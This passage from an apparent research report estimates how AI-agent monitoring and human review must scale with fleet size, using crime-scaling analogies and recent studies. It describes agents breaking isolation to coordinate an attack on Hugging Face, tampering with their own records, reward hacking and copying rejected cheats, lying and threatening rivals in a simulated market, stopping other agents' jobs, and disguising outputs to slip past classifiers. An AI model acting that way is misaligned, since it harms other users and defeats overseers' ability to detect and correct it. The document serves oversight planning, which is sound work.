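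The last row uses McCrary's finding that crime rises nearly one-for-one with a city's population. That figure very probably holds the number of police fixed. If so, c is about 1, and the company with 10 monitors could keep incidents per agent constant with the same 10 monitors for 10,000 agents. It would need 1,000 monitors to keep the total number of incidents constant.

"Nearly" allows for small differences. With an e of 0.5, a tenfold larger fleet would require 26% more monitors if c were 1.05 and about 21% fewer if c were 0.95. If police instead grow in proportion to population in McCrary's figure, c is 1.5 and monitors must grow exactly in proportion to the fleet.

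### Why the two sources disagree

Keeping the rate constant would require 21 times as many monitors if c comes from the comparison between cities, but no more than today if it comes from growth within cities. The gap is wide partly because the formula divides by e. When e is 0.5, the difference of 0.66 between a c of 1 and a c of 1.66 becomes a difference of 1.32 in the exponent for monitors.

Large cities may have a larger share of people who are likely to offend, which would exaggerate the effect of population size, but this can't explain most of the gap. Halving the excess lowers b from 1.16 to 1.08, which would still require 14 times as many monitors. Removing it entirely lowers b to 1, which would require ten times as many.

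Most of the gap comes from the correction for police. If e is 0.5 and p is 1, a c of 1 implies a b of 0.5. Comparisons between cities don't show an exponent that low. The lowest that Chang and colleagues report for violent crime is 0.85, for the 25 largest cities in 2012.

Part of the gap may exist because McCrary's figure covers only about a year of growth. People may also leave cities where crime is rising and move to cities where it is falling, which would make population growth look safer than it is.

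Errors in the data can also make c too low. Police and population tend to grow together, so a regression that underestimates how much police reduce crime will attribute part of that reduction to population growth. McCrary argues that this link between the estimates for police and population may have led earlier studies to wrong conclusions.

The 21-fold figure could also be too high, because it applies an elasticity estimated from yearly changes to differences that developed between cities over a much longer time. If the long-run effect of police is larger, fewer monitors would be enough. If e were 1, keeping the rate constant would require monitors to grow as N^1.16, or about 14-fold.

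McCrary's figure is therefore best used as a lower limit for the months just after an expansion. Relying on it for a permanent tenfold increase would be risky because it leaves out misbehaviour that takes time to develop. The comparison between cities is better evidence about the long run, but it may attribute too much of the difference in crime to numbers.

### Incidents that monitors cannot reach

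A floor on incidents can make a goal impossible to meet. In the earlier example, the company has 10,000 incidents, and more monitoring cannot reduce 4,000 of them. For the overall elasticity to start at 0.5, the elasticity for the other 6,000 must be about 0.83. Suppose both kinds of incident would grow as N^1.66 without more monitoring. The table shows how many monitors the company would need, as a multiple of today's number, to keep its incident rate constant.

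| Growth in agents | Monitors needed without a floor | Monitors needed with the floor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | 2.5 times | 3.1 times |
| 3 times | 4.3 times | 10.5 times |
| 4 times | 6.2 times | over 4,000 times |
| 10 times | 21 times | impossible |

When the fleet doubles, the floor makes little difference. Once the fleet grows slightly more than fourfold, the incidents that monitors can't reach exceed the allowed rate by themselves.

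The result depends on how fast those incidents grow. If they grow in proportion to the number of agents, they don't raise the rate, and the company needs about 6 times as many monitors for ten times the agents. This is fewer than it would need without a floor, because the incidents that monitoring can prevent respond more strongly to it than all incidents do on average.

Keeping the total constant is harder. Even if the incidents that the monitors can't catch grow only in proportion to the fleet, they exceed 10,000 once the fleet reaches 2.5 times its original size. Beyond that size, the company can prevent the total from rising only by changing what its agents can do or finding another kind of monitor.

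### Elasticities from small changes

The estimates of e mostly come from changes of a few per cent in police numbers, so the first question is how far the calculation stretches them. The formula is easier to judge when written in terms of monitors per agent:

incidents = a × N^(c−e) × (M/N)^(−e)

With 21 times the monitors for ten times the agents, each agent gets about 2.1 times as much monitoring as before. That is well beyond the increase of about a third in police hours in London after the 2005 bombings, but not absurdly far beyond it. With 2,100 times the monitors, each agent gets about 210 times as much monitoring, and we can't learn anything useful about a change that large from any police study.

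Suppose e is 0.5 until monitoring per agent has risen by a third, and 0.2 after that. This pattern would be indistinguishable from a constant 0.5 in studies of ordinary police hiring. If the fleet grew tenfold, keeping the rate constant would require 41 times as many monitors, instead of the 21 times required if e stayed at 0.5. Keeping the total constant would require about 4 million times as many, instead of 2,100.

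Some evidence suggests that e does fall. In Sherman and Weisburd's experiment, which roughly doubled patrols at crime hot spots, the elasticity e was between 0.09 and 0.20. With a b of 1.16 and a p of 1, keeping the rate constant would then require 63 to 600 times as many monitors. Police calls from a few street corners are a weak basis for this forecast, but the experiment is one of the few tests of a change this large.

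The disagreements matter much less for small expansions. If a fleet grows by 10%, the exponents in the table imply that it needs between 0% and about 20% more monitors to keep the rate constant. The proportional rule gives 10%, the middle of that range. A company growing in steps of this size could start with the proportional rule and correct it as it collects its own data, without relying on any of the tenfold figures.

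Swamping would make the formula unreliable even for moderate changes. Below a threshold like the one in the parking-lot example, e is close to zero, so the formula would give an enormous number of monitors, although a company might need only a few times as many as it has to get past the threshold.

### When attackers and defenders both grow

In the power-law formula, each halving of incidents requires multiplying the number of monitors by the same factor, and incidents never reach zero. The outlook is better if agents can misbehave only by exploiting a limited number of weak points, because monitors might eventually find nearly all of them.

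In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) model what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. In one example, both sides search the same software for vulnerabilities, or flaws an attacker could exploit. The attacker benefits only from the flaws the defender has missed, known as zero days.

If the software has V vulnerabilities, the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, the attacker can expect to have:

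zero days = A × (V − D)/V

The fraction is the chance that the defender has missed a given flaw the attacker finds. If there are ten vulnerabilities and each side finds five, each of the attacker's discoveries has a 50% chance of being a zero day, so the attacker expects to find 2.5 zero days. The table shows what happens as the two sides expand their efforts equally.

| Vulnerabilities each side finds, out of 10 | Expected zero days | Zero days per vulnerability the attacker finds |
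| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

At first, equal growth helps the attacker, because the two sides are unlikely to find the same flaws. After the halfway point, it helps the defender, who by then has found so many flaws that few remain for the attacker to exploit.

If agents are the attackers and monitors are the defenders, equal growth is the proportional rule, and whether it works depends on the company's goal. The total number of zero days rises until each side has found half the flaws, so a company trying to hold the total constant would fail at first and succeed later. But the number of zero days per unit of attacker effort falls from the start, so a company trying to hold the incident rate constant would always have more monitoring than it needs.

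The effort needed to hold the total constant also has a limit here. Suppose the attacker and defender each start by finding one of ten flaws, and the attacker's effort then grows tenfold. The defender can keep the expected number of zero days at 0.9 by finding 9.1 flaws on average, which takes 9.1 times its original effort. If each side had started by finding ten of 1,000 flaws, the defender would need about 90 times its original effort. The defender has to find roughly 90% of the flaws in both cases, so the required increase depends mainly on the share it was finding at the start. Even a 90-fold increase is far below the 2,100-fold increase in the power-law calculation.

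The model assumes, for simplicity, that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that nobody introduces new flaws during the period, and that discoveries rise in proportion to effort until no flaws are left. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that reasonable changes, such as diminishing returns to effort, did not remove the basic pattern. The defender does better if the two sides tend to find the same flaws. In the extreme case where both find them in the same order, an attacker who puts in equal effort gets nothing.

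Garfinkel and Dafoe get the same pattern from a model of a ground invasion, where an attacker looks for a weakly defended stretch of a border. A wall along half the border achieves little if the attacker can go around it, and completing the wall is worth far more than building the first half. The pattern appears whenever a fully defended point is safe, the defender can eventually defend every point fully, the attacker can exploit gaps before then, and an attack that fails at every point fails overall. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defence against drone swarms may meet these conditions but missile defence probably doesn't.

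The condition that the defender can eventually cover everything is doubtful for AI agents. A fixed set of permissions on one computer system may have a limited number of weak points, and closing one protects against every agent at once. But companies usually add agents to do more kinds of work, which brings new tools, new data and new ways to cause harm. If the number of weak points grows tenfold along with the agents and monitors, the monitors find the same share of them as before. The attackers then have ten times as many zero days, so the incident rate stays the same and the total number of incidents rises tenfold, as it does under the simplest form of the proportional rule.

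## Adjusting the estimate for AI agents

The estimates so far are based on human crime, and agents may not misbehave for the same reasons people do. In *A Criminology of Machines*, Campedelli (2025) asks whether theories of human crime can explain what happens when AI agents interact. He focuses on two theories that treat crime as learned. In differential association theory, people learn crime from close associates who approve of breaking the law. Social learning theory adds that people imitate what they see and repeat behavior that is rewarded.

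Campedelli proposes three hypotheses about how agents could differ from people. Agents may have no guilt or empathy to restrain them. They may imitate one another much faster, and in far larger numbers, than people do. And their tendency to break rules may come from optimisation rather than from persuasion by companions.

He also expects AI agents to change fraud and hacking first, because robbery and burglary require a body. The American city figures cover seven crimes, such as murder and burglary, and include hardly any of the incidents a company fears from its software agents. A planner therefore can't treat the exponent of 1.16 as a measurement of anything agents do. The mechanisms behind it might still apply to agents, and researchers have begun to test some of them.

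### Which agents can interact

The full count of N(N − 1)/2 pairs among N agents applies only if every agent can reach every other. If a company instead puts its agents into teams of nine, with no contact between teams, each team has 36 pairs, and 10,000 agents have about 40,000 pairs instead of 50 million. Pairs grow in proportion to N (an exponent of 1) when teams stay the same size, and roughly as N^2 when every agent can reach every other. If each agent's number of contacts grows as N^k, with k between 0 and 1, pairs grow as N^(1+k), much as joint crimes do in the collaboration model for cities.

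A city has little control over k, but a company has some because it can choose which channels its agents share. How much depends on who runs the other agents. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three tiers. In the first, one organisation governs every agent. In the second, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules. In the third, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. In the second and third tiers, a company's agents could gain contacts, and cause more incidents, just because other organisations deployed more agents.

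Limits on contact can also fail inside a single organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes such a failure in the attack on Hugging Face. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and meant to keep them isolated from each other. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

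If OpenAI launched 30,000 agents, a number chosen for illustration, they could have formed 450 million pairs. The 1,200 agents in contact could have formed at most 720,000 pairs, or 0.16% of that total. The share of agents that took part in the attack also depends on which agents a planner counts, since it was about 2% of the assumed 30,000 but 58% of those in contact. Of 533 agents on the message board in the hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in.

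That last figure doesn't mean that 90% of ordinary agents would join an attack if they heard about one. Anderson points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. OpenAI had also switched off its monitoring systems for these tests, so the case doesn't show how well monitors would have worked. A single event also isn't enough to estimate an exponent.

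The agents on the board were not equally connected either. METR estimates that one agent sent about 10% of all work assignments while it was active. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had at some point received work that traced back to that agent. Other coordinators became more active as its share of assignments fell, so stopping it might not have stopped the group.

### How copying could change the exponent

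Campedelli's suggestion about imitation has experimental support. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. Reward hacking here means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

We can use these two rates to see how copying might affect growth. Suppose 2% of agents cheat without any example to follow, and every agent then looks once at the work of its k contacts. The chance that at least one contact has cheated is 1 − 0.98^k. If agents that see a cheat have a 44% chance of cheating and the rest have a 2% chance, then:

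share of agents that cheat = 0.02 + 0.42 × (1 − 0.98^k)

The table compares two fleets. In the first, each agent has four contacts, and in the second, every agent reads the same shared record of work.

| Agents | Share that cheat, four contacts each | Share that cheat, shared record | Exponent since the row above, shared record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5.3% | 9.0% | |
| 100 | 5.3% | 38% | 1.63 |
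| 1,000 | 5.3% | 44% | 1.06 |
| 10,000 | 5.3% | 44% | 1.00 |

When each agent has four contacts, cheating grows exactly in proportion to the fleet. When agents share a record, cheating grows much faster at first, then in proportion to the fleet once nearly every agent has seen a cheat. A company that measured an exponent of 1.63 in a small trial would therefore badly overestimate the amount of cheating at 10,000 agents. A company that tested its agents in isolation and then gave them a shared record would underestimate it by a factor of about 20.

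The calculation assumes only one round of copying and that seeing one bad example has the same effect as seeing fifty. The starting rate also varies a lot. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any other agent's work. At that rate, almost every agent in a group of ten would see an example of cheating, so copying could raise the exponent only slightly.

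### Teams in which nobody takes responsibility

Agents can also do worse together than alone, even without copying or plotting. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers. All the agents in a team ran on the same model. The study tested five of Anthropic's Claude models, with about 30 runs for each model and arrangement.

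In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. Teams sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less for the two weakest models.

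In a second task, building a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how the same model behaves alone, or even from how a team behaved on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for somebody else. In the sepsis task, teams were less likely to test the finished system, notice harm and try to fix it. Accounting for those three behaviours reduced the average gap from 24 points to 4. In the case of the recommender, however, they consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

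The results of attempts to close the gap are evidence against the proportional rule. Giving each programmer its own reviewer, as high a ratio as the sidecar design offers, didn't reliably help, and neither did telling reviewers to look for safety problems. The best results came from making one of the existing programmers responsible for the safety of the whole system and having the manager write a safety document, which added no agents to the team. Adding reviewers may achieve little if each one examines only its own part of the system.

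*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that serve different users and compete for a shared resource. It tested up to five models in 77 scenarios involving a computing budget, a queue of software changes, a clinic's calendar, and group orders and bookings. It compared teams, in which each user had a separate agent, with a single agent serving everyone.

With the shared computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could communicate achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for the single agent. Claude Sonnet 5 teams achieved 12%, compared with 32% for the single agent. Most of these failures wasted effort rather than causing incidents, but some agents harmed one another's users. Agents based on the GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other agents' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times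 per run, and Opus 5 agents never did.

Paliskara and colleagues also varied the size of these teams. In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents and 82% of GPT-5.6 Sol agents did something during a run. In teams of sixteen, only 10% and 25% did. The number of active agents therefore fell from about 2.6 to 1.6 for Sonnet 5 and rose from about 3.3 to 4 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which gives exponents of about −0.4 and 0.1. These exponents are rough because the scenarios differed between team sizes. Still, a planner who assumed that four times as many agents meant four times as much activity would have overestimated activity for both models.

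These results don't give a scaling exponent for incidents. Srinivasan and colleagues compared one programmer with a team of nine and didn't vary the size of the programming team. The results that Paliskara and colleagues report by team size cover participation and completed work, not incidents. One obstacle to better measurements is the compute they require. Running 74 of the scenarios once each with teams of Opus 5 agents took about 3.4 billion tokens, or 46 million per scenario. A proper estimate would need many repetitions at several team sizes, including some far above sixteen.

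### Copies that fail together

People in a city differ from one another, but a company may run thousands of copies of one model, which tend to respond alike to the same input. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents divided requests between two services. A group completed all eight available jobs if it sent at least six requests to one service and at least two to the other. Groups of GPT-5.6 Sol or Gemini agents did much worse when all nine agents received the same number in their input than when each received a different one, even though the agents chose each service about equally often overall.

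People given the same information seem to spread out more than AI agents do. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) describes a route-choice experiment in which 129 of 240 people averaged less than 60 minutes and no agent did. Without the warning, though, agents based on the same model usually stayed close to an even split between the roads.

Even a weak tendency to fail together makes incidents much less regular. If each of N agents has a chance p of causing an incident in a given month, and r is the correlation between any two agents, then:

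variance of monthly incidents = N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × r]

With 10,000 agents and a p of 1%, the average is 100 incidents a month. If the agents are independent, the standard deviation is about 10, so most months have between 80 and 120. If r is just 0.01, the standard deviation is about 100. Many months might then have only a few incidents, and some might have several hundred.

A larger fleet doesn't reduce this variation. If agents were independent, the standard deviation would fall from 31% of the average at 1,000 agents to 10% at 10,000. With an r of 0.01, it stays at about 100%. Oversight that can handle an average month could therefore be overwhelmed in a bad one, even if the average incident rate never rises.

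Correlation also changes the earlier calculation for catastrophes, in which a million independent agents had a 63% chance of causing at least one in a year. If the agents always fail together, that chance is one in a million, the same as for a single agent, but all million would fail at once. Deploying more agents would then make a catastrophe larger without making it more likely.

Anderson describes two ways failures can become correlated. Agents can influence each other directly, or they can all encounter the same trigger for bad behaviour, such as a website or a shared codebase. Separating agents into small teams reduces the first risk but not the second. A monitor that runs on the same model as the agents might also fail when they do, so Anderson recommends monitoring with a different model, ideally from a different family.

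### Repairing a fault in every copy

Because copies of a model share the same weights, a developer that finds a fault in one copy can correct all of them. Police don't have this advantage, since catching one burglar doesn't let them correct every other burglar in the city.

Suppose every agent has the same fault, and each has a daily chance f of causing an incident because of it. Monitors catch any one incident with probability q, and a repair reaches every copy t days after the first catch. On average, 1/q incidents happen up to and including the first one that monitors catch. More happen while engineers work on the repair:

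incidents per fault = 1/q + N × f × t

The table uses an f of 1 in 10,000, a q of 20% and a t of five days.

| Agents | Up to the first catch | During the repair | Total | Per 1,000 agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 50 | 55 | 0.55 |

Ten times as many agents cause less than twice as many incidents at first, because the company finds the fault sooner in a larger fleet. This assumes that monitoring grows in proportion to the fleet, which keeps q at 20%. If the company adds no monitors as it grows from 1,000 agents to 10,000, q falls to 2% and the total rises to 55 incidents. That is still 5.5 per 1,000 agents, so for this kind of fault the company could keep its incident rate constant without adding monitors.

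Holding the total constant requires faster repairs. At 10,000 agents, five incidents happen during the five-day repair and at least one happens before it, so even perfect detection couldn't bring the total below six. If the company cut the repair time to half a day and kept q at 20%, the total would return to 5.5.

The advantage disappears if the fault affects every copy at once, because there is then no early warning. It also depends on one detected incident being enough to identify the cause, and on the repair working without introducing a new fault.

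Such repairs do happen. Anderson describes a simulated business competition in which Claude agents lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this to particular parts of their training, and the behaviour disappeared when the company left those parts out of Claude Opus 4.8's training. But retraining a model usually takes much longer than five days, so a company would probably need to restrict what the agents can do in the meantime.

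### Whether agents respond to the risk of being caught

Much of the effect of police seems to come from deterrence. For agents, the closest equivalent is a warning in their instructions. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The harshest set listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. The average cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, a reduction of about three-quarters. But the rate rose in four models, and some of the remaining cheating took a different form.

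This is a large effect, but it isn't an elasticity of deterrence. The harshest instructions combined a threat with a clearer statement of the rules, so either could have caused the improvement. Kouremetis also didn't vary the chance of being caught, which an extra monitor would change.

The Hugging Face case is less reassuring about what happens when agents expect a check. Within hours, agents on the message board had found a way to produce answers that would have passed their test. They thought they couldn't use it because they expected the scoring system to check how they had obtained the answers, though OpenAI hadn't set up such a check. The expected check deterred the simplest form of cheating, but the agents responded by working on far more ambitious ways to deceive the scorer, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort.

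Many agents also looked for ways to hide what they had done. METR found that at least 20% of the agents in its data showed clear interest in tampering with their own records. About 7% altered parts of them, though the alterations METR found were small tests.

Threatening an individual agent with a penalty also does little to deter it if it is willing to accept the penalty. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own scores because the results would help the group. Others tried to recruit agents that had little working budget left, and one told an agent that it had nothing to lose. Kleiman's parking lot stays in the good state because each commuter wants to avoid a fine, but the argument fails if some are willing to take fines on behalf of the rest.

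Catching an agent may not discourage the others either. In Vaid's experiments, most agents copied a cheat labelled "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down. This suggests that publicising a caught cheat, which might deter people, could teach agents how to cheat. It doesn't prove that agents ignore all penalties, since rejection is mild compared with jail.

On this evidence, I wouldn't count on deterrence when deciding how much oversight is needed. A company can still include warnings in case they help, since they take almost no effort to add.

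### Blocking instead of deterring

A monitor can prevent an incident by stopping an agent's action before it takes effect, without changing what the agent expects. Campedelli proposes a similar role for AI "policing agents", which would watch other agents and intervene when risky behaviour passes a set threshold. He admits that such a threshold is hard to define because AI systems are opaque.

Suppose monitors examine a randomly chosen share q of all actions in time to block the harmful ones, and recognise every harmful action they examine. Then:

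incidents = attempts × (1 − q)

Each additional percentage point of coverage prevents the same number of incidents, whereas the returns to adding police seem to diminish. The elasticity, q/(1 − q), rises with coverage, q. It is 0.25 when monitors examine 20% of actions, 1 at 50% and 4 at 80%.

The proportional rule is right in the case of pure blocking. If attempts per agent stay the same, q must stay constant to keep the incident rate constant, and that takes exactly ten times as many monitors for ten times as many agents.

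Holding the total constant is also much easier than the police figures suggest. If its fleet grows tenfold, a company that starts with 50% coverage must cut the share of attempts it misses from 50% to 5%. That requires 95% coverage of the larger fleet, or 19 times as many monitors. Starting from 20% coverage, it would need 46 times as many. The earlier calculation, with an elasticity fixed at 0.5, gave 2,100 times as many.

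Real monitors miss some of the harmful actions they examine. If they miss 10%, then a tenth of harmful actions get through even when monitors examine everything. The company therefore can't deploy ten times as many agents and keep the total number that get through constant just by adding monitors of the same kind.

Contact between agents would also raise the requirement. With the shared record in the copying example, the fraction of agents that cheat rises 4.3-fold as the fleet grows from 10 to 100. A company with perfect monitors and 50% coverage would need to raise coverage to 88% to keep its incident rate constant, which would take about 18 times as many monitors. It might be cheaper to keep rejected work out of the shared record, so that other agents never see it.

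### Differences between models

The number of agents appears to have a small effect compared with the differences between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs.

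The highest of these rates is about 78 times the lowest. With an exponent of 1.16, a city ten times larger has 1.45 times the crime per head. A city would have to grow to about 700 billion times its size for population alone to raise the rate 78-fold.

The exact ratio is imprecise, because at a rate of 0.8% a few more cheating runs would change it considerably. But even GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, whose results Gray Swan published a day apart, differ tenfold. With an elasticity of 0.5, a company would need 100 times as many monitors to offset a tenfold rise in incidents per agent, so choosing the better model would almost certainly cost less.

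These rates don't predict how often incidents will occur in deployment, because a benchmark uses scenarios in which cheating is possible, and ordinary work may offer fewer opportunities or more serious ones. In one of Gray Swan's examples, according to Faisal, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The harm from such a deletion depends on whose file it is. Measured rates can also be too low. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses an automated monitor to detect cheating in its own tests and treats the results as lower bounds, because the monitor may miss some cases.

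Newer models don't always behave better. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra attempted forbidden attacks in simulated tests more often than the earlier OpenAI models GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. AISI had switched off the safeguards meant to block such activity, so the tests measured what the model attempted rather than what it would have achieved.

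A change of model alters the constant a in the formula for incidents, which the calculations so far have held fixed. Suppose a company grows from 1,000 agents to 10,000, each agent performs one task, and Gray Swan's rates apply. If the company also switches from a model that cheats in 8% of runs to one that cheats in 0.8%, the number of cheating runs stays at 80. If it switches the other way, the number rises from 8 to 800. An analyst who considered only the number of agents would calculate an exponent of 0 in the first case and 2 in the second, although growth alone multiplied cheating runs by 10 in both.

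## Sizing automated monitoring and human review

A company's monitors look for faults that every copy of a model shares, block individual harmful acts, and look for agents that are working together. The work these jobs require grows at different rates as the number of agents increases, so the company can't size its oversight with a single exponent.

### Looking for shared faults

When all of a company's agents run on the same model, a monitor can find a shared fault by examining a sample of their work. Suppose the fault shows up in a share p of sessions, where a session is one agent's work on one task. The chance that n randomly chosen sessions all miss it is (1 − p)^n. To have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, the company needs to bring that down to 5%, which takes about:

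n = 3/p

For a fault that appears in 1 session in 1,000, that means about 3,000 reviews.

The formula doesn't include the size of the fleet, which makes little difference in practice. A company has to review about 2,600 sessions if ten in 10,000 have the fault, and about 2,990 if 1,000 in a million do. A company that samples a fixed percentage of its traffic therefore ends up reviewing more sessions than it needs to as its traffic grows. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that network engineers cope with heavy traffic by logging, for example, one packet in every 1,000. At that rate, 3 million sessions would give a company the 3,000 reviews it needs, but 300 million would give it 300,000.

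The sample does have to grow if the company wants to find rarer faults. A fault that appears in 1 session in 10,000 causes as many incidents in a fleet of 10,000 agents as a fault that appears in 1 session in 1,000 causes in a fleet of 1,000. To keep its total number of incidents constant as the fleet grows, the company must look for the rarer fault, which takes 30,000 reviews. The sample then grows in proportion to the fleet. If reviewers recognise the fault only half the time they see it, the company needs twice as many reviews.

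The amount of review needed also depends on how varied the deployments are. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts to identify four cybersecurity evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet. The same outside supplier had built all four. Suppose such a problem affects 1 in 100,000 of all transcripts but 1 in 100 of one supplier's. A random sample of all transcripts would need about 300,000 reviews to find it. A company with 50 suppliers could instead review 300 transcripts from each, or 15,000 in total. The number of reviews needed with this approach grows with the number of suppliers, tools and kinds of work, but hardly at all with the number of copies of the same agent.

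### Blocking individual acts

A monitor can't block an act in a session it never examined, so blocking requires examining every session. The total cost grows in proportion to the amount of agent activity, but the cost per session can fall a great deal.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains how the company cut its classifiers' overhead from 23.7% to about 1%. The original system checked users' requests and the model's answers separately, so attackers could get past it by disguising an answer so that it only made sense alongside the request. Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with one that read both sides of the exchange, which cut successful attacks by more than half but used 50% more computing.

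Anthropic then added a first stage of screening by a classifier that needs less computing. Finally, it added a probe, a very simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, which are the numbers the model computes while it processes text. The model computes these anyway, so the probe adds almost no computing. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the final system uses less than a fortieth of the computing that the combined classifier needed, and an eighth of what the two-stage system needed without probes. The two stages alone therefore cut computing to about a fifth.

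The cost of any two-stage system is:

cost = cheap check + (share passed on × careful check)

If a light check adds 0.5% to the agents' computing and sends 2% of sessions to a careful check, which adds 25% to the computing for those sessions, the two checks together add 1%. The 25% is realistic, since Anthropic found that using its small Claude 3.5 Haiku model to filter the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet added about that much.

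A company that made this change while expanding tenfold would use less computing for screening than before. If its agents originally used 100 units of computing, screening would fall from 23.7 units to 10. But the company can make the change only once. After another tenfold expansion, screening would take 100 units, because the computing used to screen each session would no longer fall.

The cheap check also limits what the whole system can catch, because the careful check is run only on the conversations that the cheap one flags. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested a check in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation right after responding. It flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. If a company used it as the only first stage, 22% of the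 potentially harmful conversations would never reach the second stage.

In 1,700 hours of testing, people made 198,000 attempts to get past the final version of Anthropic's classifier system and found only one high-risk vulnerability. However, these classifiers screen for users seeking dangerous information, such as how to make chemical weapons. An agent can misbehave in many more ways, so a company shouldn't assume that using 1% of its computing to monitor agents will work as well.

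### Looking for agents that work together

Sampling is a poor way to find coordination between agents. Suppose two agents work together and each one's behaviour looks innocent alone. A monitor that examines 30% of sessions will examine both agents' sessions only 9% of the time. If the fleet grows tenfold and the monitor examines the same number of sessions, its coverage falls to 3% and its chance of examining both falls to 0.09%.

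Larger groups are easier to notice. With 3% coverage, a monitor has about an 80% chance of examining at least two members of a group of 100. It still has to compare them to detect that their behaviour is connected.

Comparing every pair of agents takes about a hundred times as much work when the fleet grows tenfold. A company can avoid most of this work by sorting its records. For example, it could list every file and website that its agents use, and count how many agents use each one. If hundreds of supposedly isolated agents were writing to the same page, that page would stand out. The work of making this list grows roughly in proportion to the agents' activity. Reid and colleagues recommend tools of this kind, which search and cluster the records of many agents.

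The cheaper method finds only agents that leave a common trace. It would miss agents that coordinate through a route the company doesn't log, and agents that follow the same plan without communicating.

### One budget for a tenfold expansion

We can now combine the three jobs in one budget. Suppose a company has 1,000 agents, each running 20 sessions a day of 50,000 tokens. Together they produce 20,000 sessions and a billion tokens a day to monitor. The costs below are illustrative, and one unit is the cost of having a careful AI monitor read a million tokens.

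The careful monitor reads 3,000 sessions a day to find shared faults, which uses 150 units. To block individual acts, a lighter check covers everything using 20 units and passes 1% on to the careful monitor, which uses another 10. Looking for coordination uses 50 units today by either method.

| Job | 1,000 agents | 10,000 agents, sorting records | 10,000 agents, comparing every pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
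| Finding shared faults | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Blocking individual acts | 30 | 300 | 300 |
| Finding coordination | 50 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Total | 230 | 950 | 5,450 |

The proportional rule would give the company 2,300 units. If the company can sort its records, the total it needs grows 4.1-fold, and the rule gives it more than twice that total. If it has to compare every pair, the total grows almost 24-fold, and the rule gives it less than half of what it needs. The almost 24-fold increase is close to the 21-fold increase that the city data suggested for a constant incident rate, but this is a coincidence.

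The saving from sampling shrinks as the fleet grows. At 100,000 agents, the company that sorts its records would need 8,150 units, 8.6 times as many as at 10,000. At that size, the fixed number of units needed to find shared faults is under 2% of the total, and nearly all the rest grows in proportion to activity.

The total also depends on how rare a fault the company wants to find. If it wants to find faults a tenth as common when it has 10,000 agents, the sample takes 1,500 units instead of 150, and the total rises to 2,300, the same as under the proportional rule. The company would also need monitors that miss a smaller share of individual acts, which this budget doesn't include.

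Human review needs a separate budget, measured in hours. Suppose 1 session in 1,000 triggers an alert that a person must examine for 15 minutes, and people also double-check 60 of the sampled sessions a day for 10 minutes each. With 1,000 agents, alerts take 5 hours a day and double-checking takes 10. With 10,000 agents, alerts take 50 hours a day and double-checking still takes 10, so the daily total rises from 15 hours to 60.

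### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

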